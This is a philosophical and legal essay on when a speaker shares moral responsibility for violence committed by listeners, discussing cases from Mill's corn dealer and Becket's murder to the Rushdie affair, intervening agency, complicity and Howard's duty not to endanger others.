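# Speech and Other People's Violence: Moral Responsibility and the Law of Incitement

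## What does it mean to hold a speaker responsible for someone else's violence?

People sometimes turn violent after hearing or reading what someone else has said. A preacher denounces a family and one of his congregation burns down their house, or a broadcaster names a doctor and a viewer shoots him. The basic case involves a speaker who says or publishes something, a listener who hears or reads it and may act on it, and a target whom the listener attacks. Hardly anyone denies that a sane adult who attacks somebody is responsible for it, but philosophers and lawyers have long argued about whether the speaker shares that responsibility.

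Incitement, in the ordinary sense, means urging others to commit a crime or an act of violence, and few people would excuse a man who shouts "burn it down" at a crowd carrying torches. In most disputed cases the speaker did something less explicit, such as making an accusation without asking for anything, losing his temper in front of people inclined to violence, or writing a novel. Courts in different countries also treat these cases differently, partly because each legal system has its own definition of incitement, narrower than the everyday one.

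### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Much of the disagreement comes from the different meanings of "responsible". The philosopher Nicole Vincent distinguishes six concepts of responsibility in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* and uses the distinctions to explain why disputes about responsibility arise. Three senses matter most for speech and violence.

A speaker is causally responsible for an attack if, without the speaker's words, the listener would not have attacked or would have attacked someone else. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) gives the example of a storm that is responsible for a flood, though nobody blames the storm. A speaker can also cause harm without being to blame. Suppose a man mentions over lunch where his sister now works, and his companion, who has secretly been stalking her, goes there and attacks her. The brother is causally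 responsible for the attack, but he had no way of knowing about the stalking. An attack also has many other causes of this kind, such as a shop's sale of the knife.

To hold a speaker morally responsible for someone else's violence is to blame the speaker for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this kind of responsibility from causing an outcome and from having a duty, as when someone says that the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine. People often switch between blame and duty when they talk about public speech. "Politicians have a responsibility to watch their words" states a duty that exists before anything happens, while "He is responsible for the shooting" assigns blame afterwards. The blame needs its own argument, because a politician may neglect the duty without a shooting resulting from it.

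Legal liability means that a court can punish the speaker or order them to pay damages. Legislators and judges decide when it arises, so it varies between countries in a way that blame presumably does not. It also does not follow blame closely. The philosopher Jeffrey Howard points out in *Freedom of Speech* that existing law may protect too little speech, as when a state makes blasphemy a crime, or arguably too much.

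Discussions of blame often confuse whether it was wrong to say something with whether the speaker is responsible for the attack that followed. Imagine two men who give the same furious speech to two similar crowds. Rain sends the first crowd home, and the second crowd beats a man to death. If the speech was wrong, it was equally wrong both times, but only the second speaker has a death to answer for. Speech can also contribute to violence without being wrong. A witness who truthfully names a murderer in court may prompt the victim's brother to kill him. Her testimony was a cause of the killing, but she did nothing wrong by giving it. An editor who prints a lie about a merchant wrongs him even if no reader reacts. If a reader then breaks the merchant's arm, the wrongness of the lie is not enough to show that the editor is responsible for the injury.

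### Five cases

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill considered the opinion that corn dealers, who traded in grain, are "starvers of the poor". Poor people of the time accused the dealers of keeping bread expensive on purpose, according to *The tweet police*, an opinion column in The Spectator. Mill thought that the authorities might justly punish a man who voiced the opinion to "an excited mob assembled before the house of a corn-dealer".

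The orator outside the house is the closest of the five to plain incitement, but in Mill's telling he only states an opinion about an occupation and does not ask anyone to do anything. His opinion becomes, in Mill's phrase, "a positive instigation to some mischievous act" because he gives it to an excited crowd in front of the house. Mill added that handing the same words round the mob on a placard would be just as punishable, so it does not matter whether the mob hears the words or reads them. He also did not make punishment depend on the mob's actually attacking the house.

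In the second case, a newspaper prints the same charge. Mill held that the authorities should leave it alone, because he thought the benefits of open argument outweighed the harms. The editor cannot see the paper's thousands of readers, and they have time to think. If one of them attacks a dealer a week later, the printed charge may have contributed as much to that attack as the orator's speech did to a riot. The question is whether distance, delay and an unknown audience lessen the editor's blame or only make it unwise for the state to punish. Mill's claim is about punishment, so it does not settle whether the editor is partly to blame for the dealer's injuries.

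In the third case, from December 1170, Henry II of England was holding his Christmas court in Normandy, furious that Thomas Becket, the archbishop of Canterbury, would not absolve the English bishops he had excommunicated. The British Library (2015) quotes Henry complaining about the "miserable drones and traitors" of his own household, who let a "low-born clerk" treat their lord with contempt. The famous line "Will no one rid me of this turbulent priest?" dates from the eighteenth century. Four of Henry's knights crossed the Channel and killed Becket in his cathedral. According to one contemporary account, the Medieval Sourcebook's *The Chronicle of "Benedict of Peterborough"*, they left secretly, without the king's knowledge, because they had seen how disturbed he was.

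The royal clerk Roger of Hoveden reports in *The Chronicle* that in 1172 Henry swore on relics and the Gospels, before two cardinals sent by the pope, that he had neither commanded nor wished Becket's killing. Henry also said he feared that the knights had done it because of the agitation they had seen in him. He thus denied intent but conceded that he might have been a cause. He accepted a penance that included paying for two hundred knights to defend Jerusalem for a year and restoring the lands of the church of Canterbury. But he also had urgent political reasons to make peace with the pope, so the penance is not clear evidence that he felt guilty. Some contemporaries blamed others as well. One letter to the pope that Roger copied out calls Henry a new Herod and says that three bishops who had encouraged him had, in truth, slain Becket. A king's outburst in front of men who depend on his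 favour can have the effect of an order even if he does not mean it as one.

In the fourth case the speaker is a novelist, Salman Rushdie, who published *The Satanic Verses* in 1988. Some Muslims found parts of it blasphemous. Over the following years at least 45 people died in riots over the book, someone stabbed its Japanese translator to death, and its Italian translator and Norwegian publisher survived attacks, according to ABC News' *Man convicted in terrorism trial over 2022 stabbing of author Salman Rushdie* (2026). In August 2022 Hadi Matar stabbed Rushdie fifteen times on a stage in New York State and blinded him in one eye.

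Rushdie neither called for violence nor wanted it. His case raises the question of whether speakers can ever be responsible when others respond with violence that nobody on the speaker's side called for. Rossi (2022), in *Is It Always Wrong to Blame the Victim?*, compares Rushdie with Terry Jones, a Florida pastor who burned a Quran on a livestream in 2011. Some weeks later, an Afghan mob roused by sermons and speeches against the burning killed seven United Nations employees. Jones had not been violent either, but almost everybody blamed him. Rossi is sure that blaming Rushdie is perverse, but he argues that Rushdie's peacefulness cannot be the whole reason, because then Jones would be blameless too.

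The second speaker in the Rushdie affair was Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini. In 1989 he called for the novelist's death, which is incitement in the ordinary sense if anything is. Yet the stabbing came thirty-three years later, and the attacker was born in the late 1990s. In July 2026 a federal jury convicted him of terrorism charges after prosecutors showed messages in which he kept returning to Khomeini's edict. His lawyer replied that the government had no proof of what his client was thinking. Proving what moved the attacker is the usual difficulty in holding a speaker causally responsible, and it arose here even though he had left a long written record.

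The fifth case is a type of situation with no single famous example. Someone comes to believe that a group of people is doing grave harm and says so in public. For example, a nurse who is convinced that the staff of a care home are abusing the residents publicly names them, and a listener who believes her assaults one of them. She may be right, in which case she did what a decent person should do, or she may be sincerely mistaken. Either way, the graver the harm she describes, the more reason a listener seems to have for using force, so the warnings most worth giving are also the most dangerous to give. The case tests how much a speaker's responsibility depends on her sincerity, the truth of her claim and her care with the evidence.

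Mill observed that people constantly misstate the facts and their opponents' views in perfect good faith, so that it is rarely fair to call them morally culpable, and that the law has even less business interfering. He still wanted public opinion to condemn anyone whose way of arguing showed malice, bigotry or a lack of candour. But he was writing about opponents in a debate, and the nurse is accusing people of deeds. A careless accusation of cruelty can do a kind of damage that misstating someone's theology usually does not.

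### Intention, recklessness and negligence

Whether a speaker deserves blame depends largely on the speaker's state of mind about the violence. Nearly all speakers mean to say their words, but they differ in what they intend or expect the words to cause. Someone who intends a harm aims at it. A reckless person knows there is a risk of harm and takes it without a good enough reason. A negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person in the same position would have noticed.

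Henry's outburst could have been a case of intention, recklessness or negligence. If he hoped that somebody would act on his words, he intended the attack. If he saw the look on the knights' faces, understood what such men might do, and went on raging because it was a relief, he was reckless. If he never considered the danger, though any sensible king would have, he was negligent. When he swore that he had neither commanded nor wished the death, he denied only intention. He could still have been reckless or negligent, which may be why the oath did not end the matter.

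Recklessness means taking a risk without a good enough reason, so a speaker who knows that a speech might provoke somebody to violence is not necessarily reckless. The witness in the murder trial may know about the brother's temper and still have an excellent reason to testify. Disagreements about a speaker's recklessness are therefore often about how much the speech was worth, not about what the speaker foresaw.

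Negligence is the contested member of the group because a negligent person, by definition, was not thinking about the danger. Greenberg's *What Does It Say About Me* compares two replies to that worry. One, which he takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, is that people can be responsible for an oversight if they were able to do better. Greenberg also notes that sceptics usually object to punishing negligence as a crime, but only sometimes to making negligent people pay for the damage.

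### Crimes, lawsuits and protected speech

Those two objections correspond to two branches of law. In a criminal case the state prosecutes, and a convicted defendant faces prison, a fine or some other punishment. In a civil case the injured person, or the family of someone who has died, sues for money. English and American courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict, while someone suing for damages normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The same speech can lead to both kinds of case.

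The difference between criminal and civil law matters more for speech than for most conduct, because the two tend to raise different questions. In many countries, incitement is a crime as soon as the speaker utters the words, whether or not anybody acts on them, so prosecutors need not prove that the words caused an attack. Someone who sues a speaker over a broken arm, by contrast, has to show that the speech caused the injury. Prosecutors can also charge the speaker with complicity, which means sharing in another person's wrong by encouraging or helping it. A speaker convicted on that basis is guilty of the attack itself.

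Protected speech is speech that a constitution or a human rights treaty forbids the state to punish for its content. Such speech can still be morally wrong. Howard gives one reason to protect it anyway, which is that even if nobody has a moral right to engage in hate speech, it may be too risky to trust governments with the power to suppress it. American protection is unusually broad and covers the advocacy of crime in the abstract, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia explains. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish a speaker for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speaker directs the advocacy to producing imminent lawless action and it is likely to produce such action. That rule protects Mill's newspaper. It would allow the state to punish his orator only if he meant to provoke immediate lawbreaking and the crowd was likely to act.

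## Does the attacker's free choice clear the speaker?

The usual defence of a speaker whose listener turns violent is that the listener was an adult who made up his own mind. Nobody forced Henry II's knights to cross the Channel. Philosophers and lawyers call someone like the knights an intervening agent, a person whose free choice comes between someone else's act and the final harm. On one influential view, the last person to choose freely in such a sequence takes over the responsibility from everyone before him.

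H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the view its classic form in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In their example, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. If an ordinary breeze fans the flames, he has caused the forest fire, but if the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has caused it. Their rule for criminal cases, quoted by Bazargan-Forward in *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (2016), is that the "free, deliberate and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first of responsibility, so long as the two are not acting together. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on this rule to quash the manslaughter conviction of a man who had handed a drug user a syringe of heroin, which the user then injected himself.

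Behind the rule is an idea about who owns an act. Antje du Bois-Pedain (2021), in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, traces it to philosophers who thought that if one person's will governs an act, the act cannot also be somebody else's doing. Applied to a speaker, the argument needs four premises:

- The listener chose freely. He was an adult of sound mind, and nobody was threatening him.
- He knew what he was doing.
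- Nobody can cause another person's free and informed act.
- A speaker is responsible for an attack only if the speaker caused it.

If all four are true, the speaker is not responsible for the attack, however bad the speech was.

### A child, and Othello

Sometimes the listener is not free or does not know what he is doing. Suppose an uncle tells his five-year-old nephew to push a toddler into a pond, and the toddler drowns. The boy barely understands what drowning is, so the uncle is to blame for the death just as if he had used a machine. In a dissertation on accomplices, Capps gives the example of a man who programs a drone to take someone's wallet. The man is a thief even though he never touches it.

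The argument becomes harder to defend as the nephew grows up. Suppose the uncle gives him a similar order at ten, fifteen and twenty, with the same malice each time, and the nephew obeys. The nephew's blame increases with age. If a free choice by the second person clears the first, the uncle's blame must shrink over the same years and finally disappear, even though his conduct is no better.

Iago is a harder case. In Shakespeare's play, he convinces Othello that Othello's wife, Desdemona, has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Othello is an adult and nobody threatens him, so a defender of the argument can blame Iago for the murder only by saying that Othello was not properly informed. But Othello knows that he is killing Desdemona, and he would have had no justification even if she had been unfaithful.

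The same ambiguity arose in the English case of Field, which du Bois-Pedain discusses. Field secretly drugged a man for months to make him believe he was losing his mind. He then encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky, intending the drink to kill him, and the man died. The Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction, reasoning that the victim's decision to drink was uninformed because he did not know what Field intended. Du Bois-Pedain agrees that Field caused the death but rejects that reasoning, since the man knew he was drinking whisky.

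Deception is not essential to the speaker's blame. In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg (2023) imagines that Stringer wants Mouzone dead. Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the lover of Omar, a notorious armed robber who thinks the death was an accident. He tells Omar the truth, expecting with a probability of 0.8 that Mouzone will die as a result. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he decides to kill Mouzone and does so. Unlike Iago, Stringer does not lie, and Omar is as free and well informed as any killer. Yet Stringer hardly seems less to blame for Mouzone's death than Iago is for Desdemona's.

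Iago's lie does matter to how we judge Othello. Murray and Lombrozo confirmed in an experiment that people hold a manipulated agent less responsible for what he does, and Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, studied how a third party's intentions change people's judgments of the person who commits the act. So the lie may be a reason to pity Othello, but Iago would be responsible even if he had not lied.

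### Can anyone cause a free act?

If Stringer is responsible, either he caused Omar's free act or a person can be responsible for an act without causing it. In *Incitement*, Carr (2021) describes a dilemma for the causal option. If the causal link between a speaker's words and a listener's act is strong enough, the case looks like coercion and the listener is hardly to blame. If the link is weak enough to leave the listener his autonomy, he seems to have acted on his own.

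The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in "Causing Voluntary Actions" that people trigger one another's actions all the time, and that the connection can be stronger or weaker. If a man hits a bus driver because a passenger remarked that the bus was late, the explanation lies almost entirely in the man himself. If a father attacks a neighbour after hearing in detail how the neighbour abused his daughter, the news explains much more. On this view, the stronger the stimulus a speaker supplies, the more the resulting act belongs to the speaker as well, even though the attacker still decided to do it.

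Du Bois-Pedain applies this to the case of a woman who poured acid over her sleeping former lover. He was in constant pain and needed full-time nursing, but he hoped to recover. He asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it is legal, only after doctors ruled that out. His decision was free and carefully considered. Du Bois-Pedain argues that the woman nonetheless caused his death, because it took the ruin of his life to bring him to that decision. The jury did not convict her of murder, but the judge had asked it a different question, whether his suicide was reasonably foreseeable when she attacked him.

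Feinberg's other test is how "expectable" the reaction was. The more expectable an act is, voluntary or not, the less reason there is to say that it breaks the causal connection. His two tests conflict in the case of a hothead. It takes little to set him off, so his own character explains most of the outburst, but anyone who knows him would expect it. Du Bois-Pedain resolves the conflict by looking at what the person who provoked him knew. Someone who consciously exploits another's weakness cannot excuse himself by saying that the other was easily provoked. If Henry knew how badly his knights wanted to please him and exploited it, their eagerness does not excuse him.

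Some philosophers object that a free act cannot have an outside cause. Blomberg replies that this view cannot make sense of ordinary exchanges such as asking a stranger for directions and getting an answer. He also asks us to suppose that Stringer poisons Mouzone's food, and Omar, who has the antidote, freely decides to keep it in his pocket. Omar could have prevented the death, but Stringer still caused it. Telling Omar about the murder is similar, because there too Omar decides whether Stringer's act leads to a death. The comparison is imperfect, since poison kills by itself unless somebody stops it, while information does not kill by itself. But it does show that a person can still be a cause when someone else makes the last decision.

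### Hired killers and complicity

Hart and Honoré thought a person could be responsible for harm without causing it. They had a separate category for giving someone a reason to act, which covers orders, threats, bribes and advice. One person gives another a reason in this sense if the second understood what the first had said or done, treated it as at least part of his reason for acting, and decided to act only afterwards. Except in the case of advice, the first person must also have intended the second to do the act. The connection does not depend on any general law about how people behave. If a man accepts a bribe that most others would refuse, the bribe is still the reason he acted.

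They needed the category of giving someone a reason to act for cases like the hired killer. A professional who shoots a stranger for money acts freely and knows what he is doing. If people were responsible only for deaths they caused, and nobody could cause a free act, the client would be innocent of the death. Practically nobody believes that. Once giving a reason counts as a ground of responsibility, the speaker can be responsible whether or not Feinberg is right about causation.

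Criminal lawyers solved the same problem with the doctrine of complicity. The American criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish explained in 1985 why the law needed this separate route to guilt, and *Causation and Repentance* (Kreutzer, 2008) quotes his reasoning. Judges treat human actions as freely chosen, so they are unwilling to say that one person's act caused another's in the way that a spark causes a fire. They still want to punish people who persuade or help others to commit crimes, but this view of causation doesn't cover them. If someone hires a killer, complicity lets a court convict the client of the killer's crime.

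The rules of complicity therefore differ from those of causation, sometimes to the speaker's disadvantage. Prosecutors need not prove that the killer would have held back without the encouragement. An English court convicted a man for attending an illegal jazz concert and applauding it, though the musicians would presumably have played without him. Under the traditional common law, the encouragement does have to reach the person it is meant for, so someone who shouts encouragement to a deaf man in the middle of a murder is not an accomplice. The shouter would be one under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal legislation. An accomplice can receive the same punishment as the person who committed the crime, which Kreutzer thinks is too harsh when the help or encouragement made no difference.

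The philosopher Alan Gewirth defended a moral version of the argument from free choice, without the lawyers' exceptions. In "Are There Any Absolute Rights?" (1981), Gewirth imagined terrorists who threaten to destroy a city with nuclear weapons unless a man called Abrams tortures his mother to death. He held that Abrams must refuse and would not be responsible for the deaths. Under his "principle of the intervening action", you are not morally responsible for a harm if, after you act, another person produces it knowingly and intentionally, or recklessly. He applied the principle to Martin Luther King, whose critics blamed him for the riots and deaths that followed civil rights demonstrations. Gewirth held King's opponents responsible instead.

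The verdict on King is attractive, but the principle is a bad reason for it. Read literally, it also clears the client, because the hired killer knowingly and intentionally causes the death after the client has paid. The philosopher Michael Green applied the principle to other cases in his teaching notes, *Gewirth's absolutism* (2007). If the terrorists had demanded only Abrams's car, the principle would still relieve him of responsibility for the city if he refused. And if Abrams gave in and tortured his mother, his act would come between the terrorists' threat and her death, so he alone would be responsible. Green thought these results cast doubt on using the principle to defend Gewirth's position. King's innocence must have some other basis, such as what he was asking people to do and how.

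### From robots to people

*Lethal Speech* (2017), a post on the website of the radio programme Philosophy Talk, starts with a speaker who is plainly a murderer and changes one detail at a time.

In the post's first case, a man owns a robot that stabs anyone he names after the word "kill", and he uses it to kill Frank Jones. In the second, a woman's robot also responds to statements, so she can have Jones killed by saying that he is a cockroach. The third robot is unreliable, and the same insult gives it only a 35 per cent chance of setting out to kill him. In the fourth case, a woman has many robots, and each becomes somewhat more likely to kill a random member of an ethnic group whenever she calls the group cockroaches. She is guessing at the odds and has no idea who will die. In the fifth, people replace the robots, and her words increase their motivation to kill. In the sixth, many people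 speak, and they make a difference together though none does alone. The post places most of the hate propagandists of Nazi Germany and of Rwanda in 1994 in this last group. Much further along the series is a society in which nobody is remotely murderous, where the post considers a slur ugly but not lethal.

The first four cases show that a speaker can be guilty of a killing without giving an order, being certain of the result or having a particular victim in mind, though people often look for these features in incitement. Someone persuaded by Hart and Honoré could accept all that and still object when people replace the robots, and the post contains no separate argument for that step.

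Suppose, though, that the woman knows the odds, and they are the same for the people as for the robots. One can argue that before she speaks, she has the same reason to keep quiet in both cases, because somebody will probably die if she does not. Her listeners' freedom does change who else is to blame afterwards, since the people, unlike the robots, could have refused. The sixth case raises a different difficulty, because no single speaker there changes the outcome, and that would be just as puzzling if the listeners were robots.

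The post's author admits that the series can also be run backwards, from the harmless slur to the conclusion that the propagandists did not kill either. So a chain of small changes cannot settle where guilt begins. But the comparison between the fourth and fifth cases does not depend on the chain, because only one thing changes between them.

### Full blame for two people

Blaming the speaker does not by itself reduce the attacker's blame, though people who resist blaming the speaker often worry that it does. Their worry would be justified if each attack carried a fixed amount of responsibility, so that whatever the speaker took on came off the attacker's share. Damages work roughly like that, because a court that orders two defendants to pay for one broken arm divides a single sum between them. Blame isn't divided this way. When a client hires two killers instead of one, the second killer's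 guilt does not reduce the client's or the first killer's.

Michael Zimmerman argued in "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985) against the idea that a later person's free act in itself relieves the earlier person of responsibility. In "Sharing Responsibility", from the same year, he distinguished full responsibility from sole responsibility. Blomberg relies on the same distinction. He compares Stringer's conversation with Omar to a second case in which Stringer shoots at Mouzone himself, again with a probability of 0.8 that Mouzone dies. In both cases Stringer moves his lips or his finger to bring about a death, and the death happens roughly as he planned. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully to blame both times. In the first case, Omar is fully to blame too.

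One objection is that Stringer lacks real control because his plan depends on Omar, who might see a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Some philosophers therefore hold that responsibility for a result belongs to the person whose intention most reliably produced it, usually the attacker. Blomberg replies that some people are very reliable, as Omar may be when it comes to revenge, and that someone who murders with an absurdly complicated machine is still a murderer even though the machine could easily have jammed.

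His conclusion depends on the assumption that people can be to blame for results that are partly a matter of luck. Someone who rejects that assumption would blame Stringer only for what he did and intended, but would have to say the same when Stringer uses the gun himself. Either way, Omar's free choice does not change how much Stringer is to blame.

### How much the choice reduces the speaker's blame

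The listener's choice does change the kind of responsibility a speaker can have. Stringer is to blame for the killing but did not commit it. *America*, a Catholic magazine, applies a distinction from the philosopher Christopher Kutz to *Othello*. Othello alone is accountable as the one who committed the murder, while Iago is accountable for it in a broader, "inclusive" sense. A speaker can also wrong the listener by turning him into a murderer, as Blomberg notes, whereas a person who fires a gun does not wrong the gun.

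The attacker's free choice seems to reduce a speaker's blame very little, if at all, when the speaker intends the attack. Speakers who only risk causing violence are harder to judge. Blomberg thinks they can share responsibility, but less than fully, because recklessness is a lesser fault than intent. He says the same about people who recklessly do harm with their own hands.

Many people feel that blame should be discounted further when the harm passed through somebody else. In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) tried to find out why. A father lends his car to his daredevil son, knowing that he has not learned to drive, and the son kills someone. Most people think the father deserves less punishment than the son. The father's act was less likely to end in a death, since the son still had to drive recklessly, but this does not seem to explain the difference. Kadish compares a driver who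 takes a car with bald tyres and bad brakes over a mountain road in winter, and kills a hitchhiker only because it suddenly rains, the road freezes and the hitchhiker happens to be standing there. Each of those events was also uncertain, yet none of them lessens the driver's blame.

People treat a harm differently when a human decision brings it about, however likely the harm was. Kadish wrote that he did not find this distinction rationally convincing and suspected that it was a product of evolution. He still thought that lawmakers could not stray too far from such feelings without losing public support. That is a reason for caution about punishing speakers, but it does not show that they are less to blame.

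Probability matters in its own right, and it often favours the speaker. If a speech raises the chance of an attack by ten percentage points, and half of such attacks are fatal, the speaker adds five points to the risk of a death and the attacker adds fifty. Bazargan-Forward gives a case in which the order is reversed. Someone's act has a 95 per cent chance of prompting a competent person who would succeed 95 per cent of the time, and a 5 per cent chance of prompting an incompetent one who would succeed 5 per cent of the time. If the incompetent one happens to act, he creates far less danger than the person who prompted him. Similarly, a speaker who rouses a large and violent crowd could create more danger than the attacker if the only person to act is a clumsy man with a knife.

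Bazargan-Forward's explanation of why the attacker is usually worse does not require reducing the speaker's responsibility. In his example, an employee carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The employee is partly responsible for the damage. But the vandal has wronged the employee as well as the owners, because he used the employee's mistake for a purpose the employee rejects and made him answerable for the result. The vandal therefore commits two wrongs and the employee one. If the employee had forgotten the parking brake and strong winds had pushed the bulldozer into a wall, he would have been equally unlucky, but nobody would have wronged him.

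A careless speaker whose words prompt an attack the speaker never wanted can make the same complaint against the attacker. The complaint justifies making the attacker bear more of the loss, but it does not reduce the speaker's own fault. Ayatollah Khomeini could not have made that complaint about the man who stabbed Salman Rushdie, because Khomeini had called for Rushdie to be killed.

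## What makes a speaker morally at fault?

If a listener's free choice does not clear the speaker, how much the speaker is to blame depends on the speaker's own conduct. In real cases, the factors that increase blame tend to occur together, because someone who wants an attack will usually also pick a violent audience and lie to it. Comparing two speakers who differ in only one factor makes it easier to see what that factor contributes.

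### Intention and foresight

At a tenants' meeting, an organiser reads out a landlord's home address, hoping that somebody will go there and beat him up. At another meeting, a second organiser reads out her landlord's address so that the tenants can write to him, although two of them have told her they would like to break his legs. Suppose both landlords are equally likely to be attacked. The first organiser still seems worse, because he has made the landlord's injury his goal. If nobody attacked the landlord, the first organiser would look for another way to get him hurt, whereas the second would be relieved.

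A speaker who does not want violence can still be at fault for it. Howard argues in *Is dangerous speech free speech* that bad intentions make a person more blameworthy, but that an act is wrong chiefly because of its effect on other people's rights and interests. In *Extreme Speech, Democratic Deliberation, and Social Media*, Howard (2022) compares such cases to selling an automatic weapon to somebody who foreseeably plans to use it on others. The seller may want only the money. Howard also draws on Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's work on complicity, which holds that a person is complicit if she knew, or ought to have known, that she was contributing to somebody else's wrong. The "ought to have known" standard covers an organiser who missed threats because he was looking at his phone. He is negligent rather than reckless, so he is less to blame than a speaker who heard the threats and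 went ahead.

### What the words do

A man stands with two friends outside the house of a witness who testified against their brother. He could tell them who lives there, accuse the witness of having lied in court, say that such people deserve a beating, or urge them to go in and beat him. If the friends work for him, he could order them to. If he wants the beating in every case, and the friends are equally likely to carry it out, his choice of words makes little difference to his fault. In Blomberg's example, Stringer never asked Omar to kill Mouzone, but he was no better than if he had.

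The man's words matter much more if he does not want a beating to happen. Information and accusations have many uses apart from violence, so he may have had an innocent reason to point out the house. A call for a beating has hardly any other use, so someone who shouts "break his arm" without wanting it to happen has to explain himself, for example by saying that he was joking or drunk.

In *Speech, Crime, and the Uses of Language* (1989), the American legal scholar Kent Greenawalt sorted utterances by what they do. Statements of fact and value tell listeners something. Orders, threats and offers of payment change the listener's situation, because he now stands to gain or lose something. Greenawalt thought that the reasons for free speech apply to statements but hardly at all to an offer such as payment for a killing. He placed requests and encouragement in between. A stranger who says "Go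 on, hit him" neither reports anything nor gives the listener anything to gain.

His categories are about freedom of speech and do not rank speakers by blame. A justification can be worse than a call to act. During the 1994 genocide, a presenter on Rwandan radio told her audience that the Tutsi were cockroaches who would get what they deserved when the army arrived. She did not ask listeners to do anything, but her remark was far worse than a drunk's shout of "hit him" at a brawl, because a listener who accepted it could apply it to every Tutsi he met, while the shout concerned only one man.

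### Truth and care

Two parents in different streets each post online that a neighbour has a conviction for assaulting children. One has read the court record, and the other heard it from her hairdresser. Both claims are true, and in each street someone attacks the man. The parent who relied on gossip is more at fault, because she would have posted the same thing if it had been false. Suppose instead that both parents had read the record, but in one case a clerk had entered the wrong name. That outcome is much worse, because an innocent man has been falsely accused as well as attacked. But the parent who trusted the incorrect record was as careful as the other one and does not seem any more to blame.

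Care therefore affects the speaker's fault more directly than truth does. Truth matters because it often makes a claim worth publishing. Families in the street can use a warning only if it is true. But saying something true can still be wrong, as the landlord's address shows, since it was accurate at both tenants' meetings.

### Authority and the audience

A speaker's authority makes an attack more likely and can make a complaint sound like permission. If a stable groom had shouted Henry II's complaint about Becket in the same hall, nobody would have crossed the Channel to attack the archbishop. The king's favour gave the knights something to gain, and his anger may have suggested that he would forgive them.

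Influence over followers also gives a speaker the power to stop an attack. Howard (2019), in *Terror, Hate and the Demands of Counter-Speech*, argues that everybody has a duty to speak against calls for wrongful violence, as part of the ordinary duty to rescue people from danger when doing so is not an unreasonable burden. He is writing about ordinary citizens, but his reasoning implies that the duty is heaviest for someone whose followers would listen. A leader who learns that her supporters have set out to attack somebody and says nothing is at fault for her silence, even if her original remark was harmless.

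A speaker's fault also depends on how volatile he knows the audience to be, or would know it to be if he took ordinary care. Suppose a comedian performs the same furious routine about traffic wardens at a conference of retired librarians and at a club where, after last week's show, several men went out and beat up a warden. If he knows about the beating, he is reckless to perform the routine at the club, but only rude to perform it at the conference. If he has just flown in from abroad and nobody has told him about the beating, he is hardly to blame in either place.

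### Howard's duty not to endanger

Authority, volatile audiences and careless accusations all expose other people to danger. Howard made that danger the basis of a theory of speakers' duties in *Dangerous Speech* (2019), and incitement is the central example in his book *Setting Fire to Reason* (2026). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Without a compelling reason, people must not put innocent others in danger of serious harm. They owe this to the people in danger.
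2. Someone can breach that duty through another person's free choice, as the gun seller does.
3. Urging people to commit wrongful violence makes it more likely that they will.
4. So urging wrongful violence normally breaches a duty to those whom the listeners might attack.
5. The moral right to free speech does not protect speech that breaches this duty.
6. Whether the state should enforce the duty is a separate question, which depends on whether a law is necessary and whether its costs are proportionate.

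In the book's version of the duty, speakers must "refrain from speech that endangers others by promoting clearly wrongful harms", as the political scientist Thomas Keck quotes it in his review, *There's No Right to Incite Obvious Harms* (2026). Speakers owe this duty to potential victims, so it applies whether or not the victims hear the speech or take offence. Howard notes in *Free Speech and Hate Speech* (2019) that it applies even to speech on a website that only like-minded people visit.

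Howard also suggests there, following the philosopher Victor Tadros, that getting someone else to kill may be worse than killing, since it adds another person's wrongdoing to the world. This is doubtful, because the victim is no worse off and most people would judge the father who lent his daredevil son a car less harshly than the son. The theory does not need the claim, because it is enough that the speaker's fault does not shrink when the listener is also at fault. It does need the third step, which is a factual claim, and Howard says his argument is strong only if such claims are true.

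The word "clearly" limits the duty considerably, because Howard applies the duty only to violations of rights that no reasonable person could deny. A columnist who argues for a war that reasonable people dispute does not breach it, even if some of his readers enlist and kill. This makes sense as a limit on what the state may restrict, because otherwise officials would have to settle contested moral questions to decide who may speak. It is less convincing as an account of blame. If the war is in fact unjust, the columnist has helped to put innocent people in danger, and the reasonable dispute over the war seems at most to excuse him.

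### Is there a moral right to urge violence?

Critics mostly attack the fifth step. Howard (2018) explains in *Should we ban dangerous speech?* that a moral right to speak means that stopping the speaker would seriously wrong him. Critics have based such a right on what we owe to listeners, speakers, fellow citizens and people as thinkers.

Thomas Scanlon argued in 1972 that people who think for themselves could not let the state protect them from forming false beliefs. On this view, silencing an advocate of violence insults his listeners, who can judge a bad argument for themselves. Howard replies that the same people are also potential victims. They want to hear arguments, but they also want protection from anyone an argument persuades to kill. He sees no reason why the wish to hear should always prevail. A defender of Scanlon's theory could say that respect for people's judgment is not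 just one more interest to weigh. That would be hard to say to a target who never agreed to bear the risk, and Scanlon later gave up much of the theory.

C. Edwin Baker, an American legal scholar, based the right to free speech on respect for speakers, who must be free to express their values even when those values are hateful. Howard grants that letting people speak only when they are right is a poor sort of respect. His preferred reply comes from the philosopher Jonathan Quong, who held that rights exist to secure everyone's freedom and equality and do not cover acts that contradict that purpose. Taken alone, Quong's principle might not protect a harmless pamphlet in favour of absolute monarchy. Howard's own exception, which covers only clearly wrongful harms, is narrower and easier to defend.

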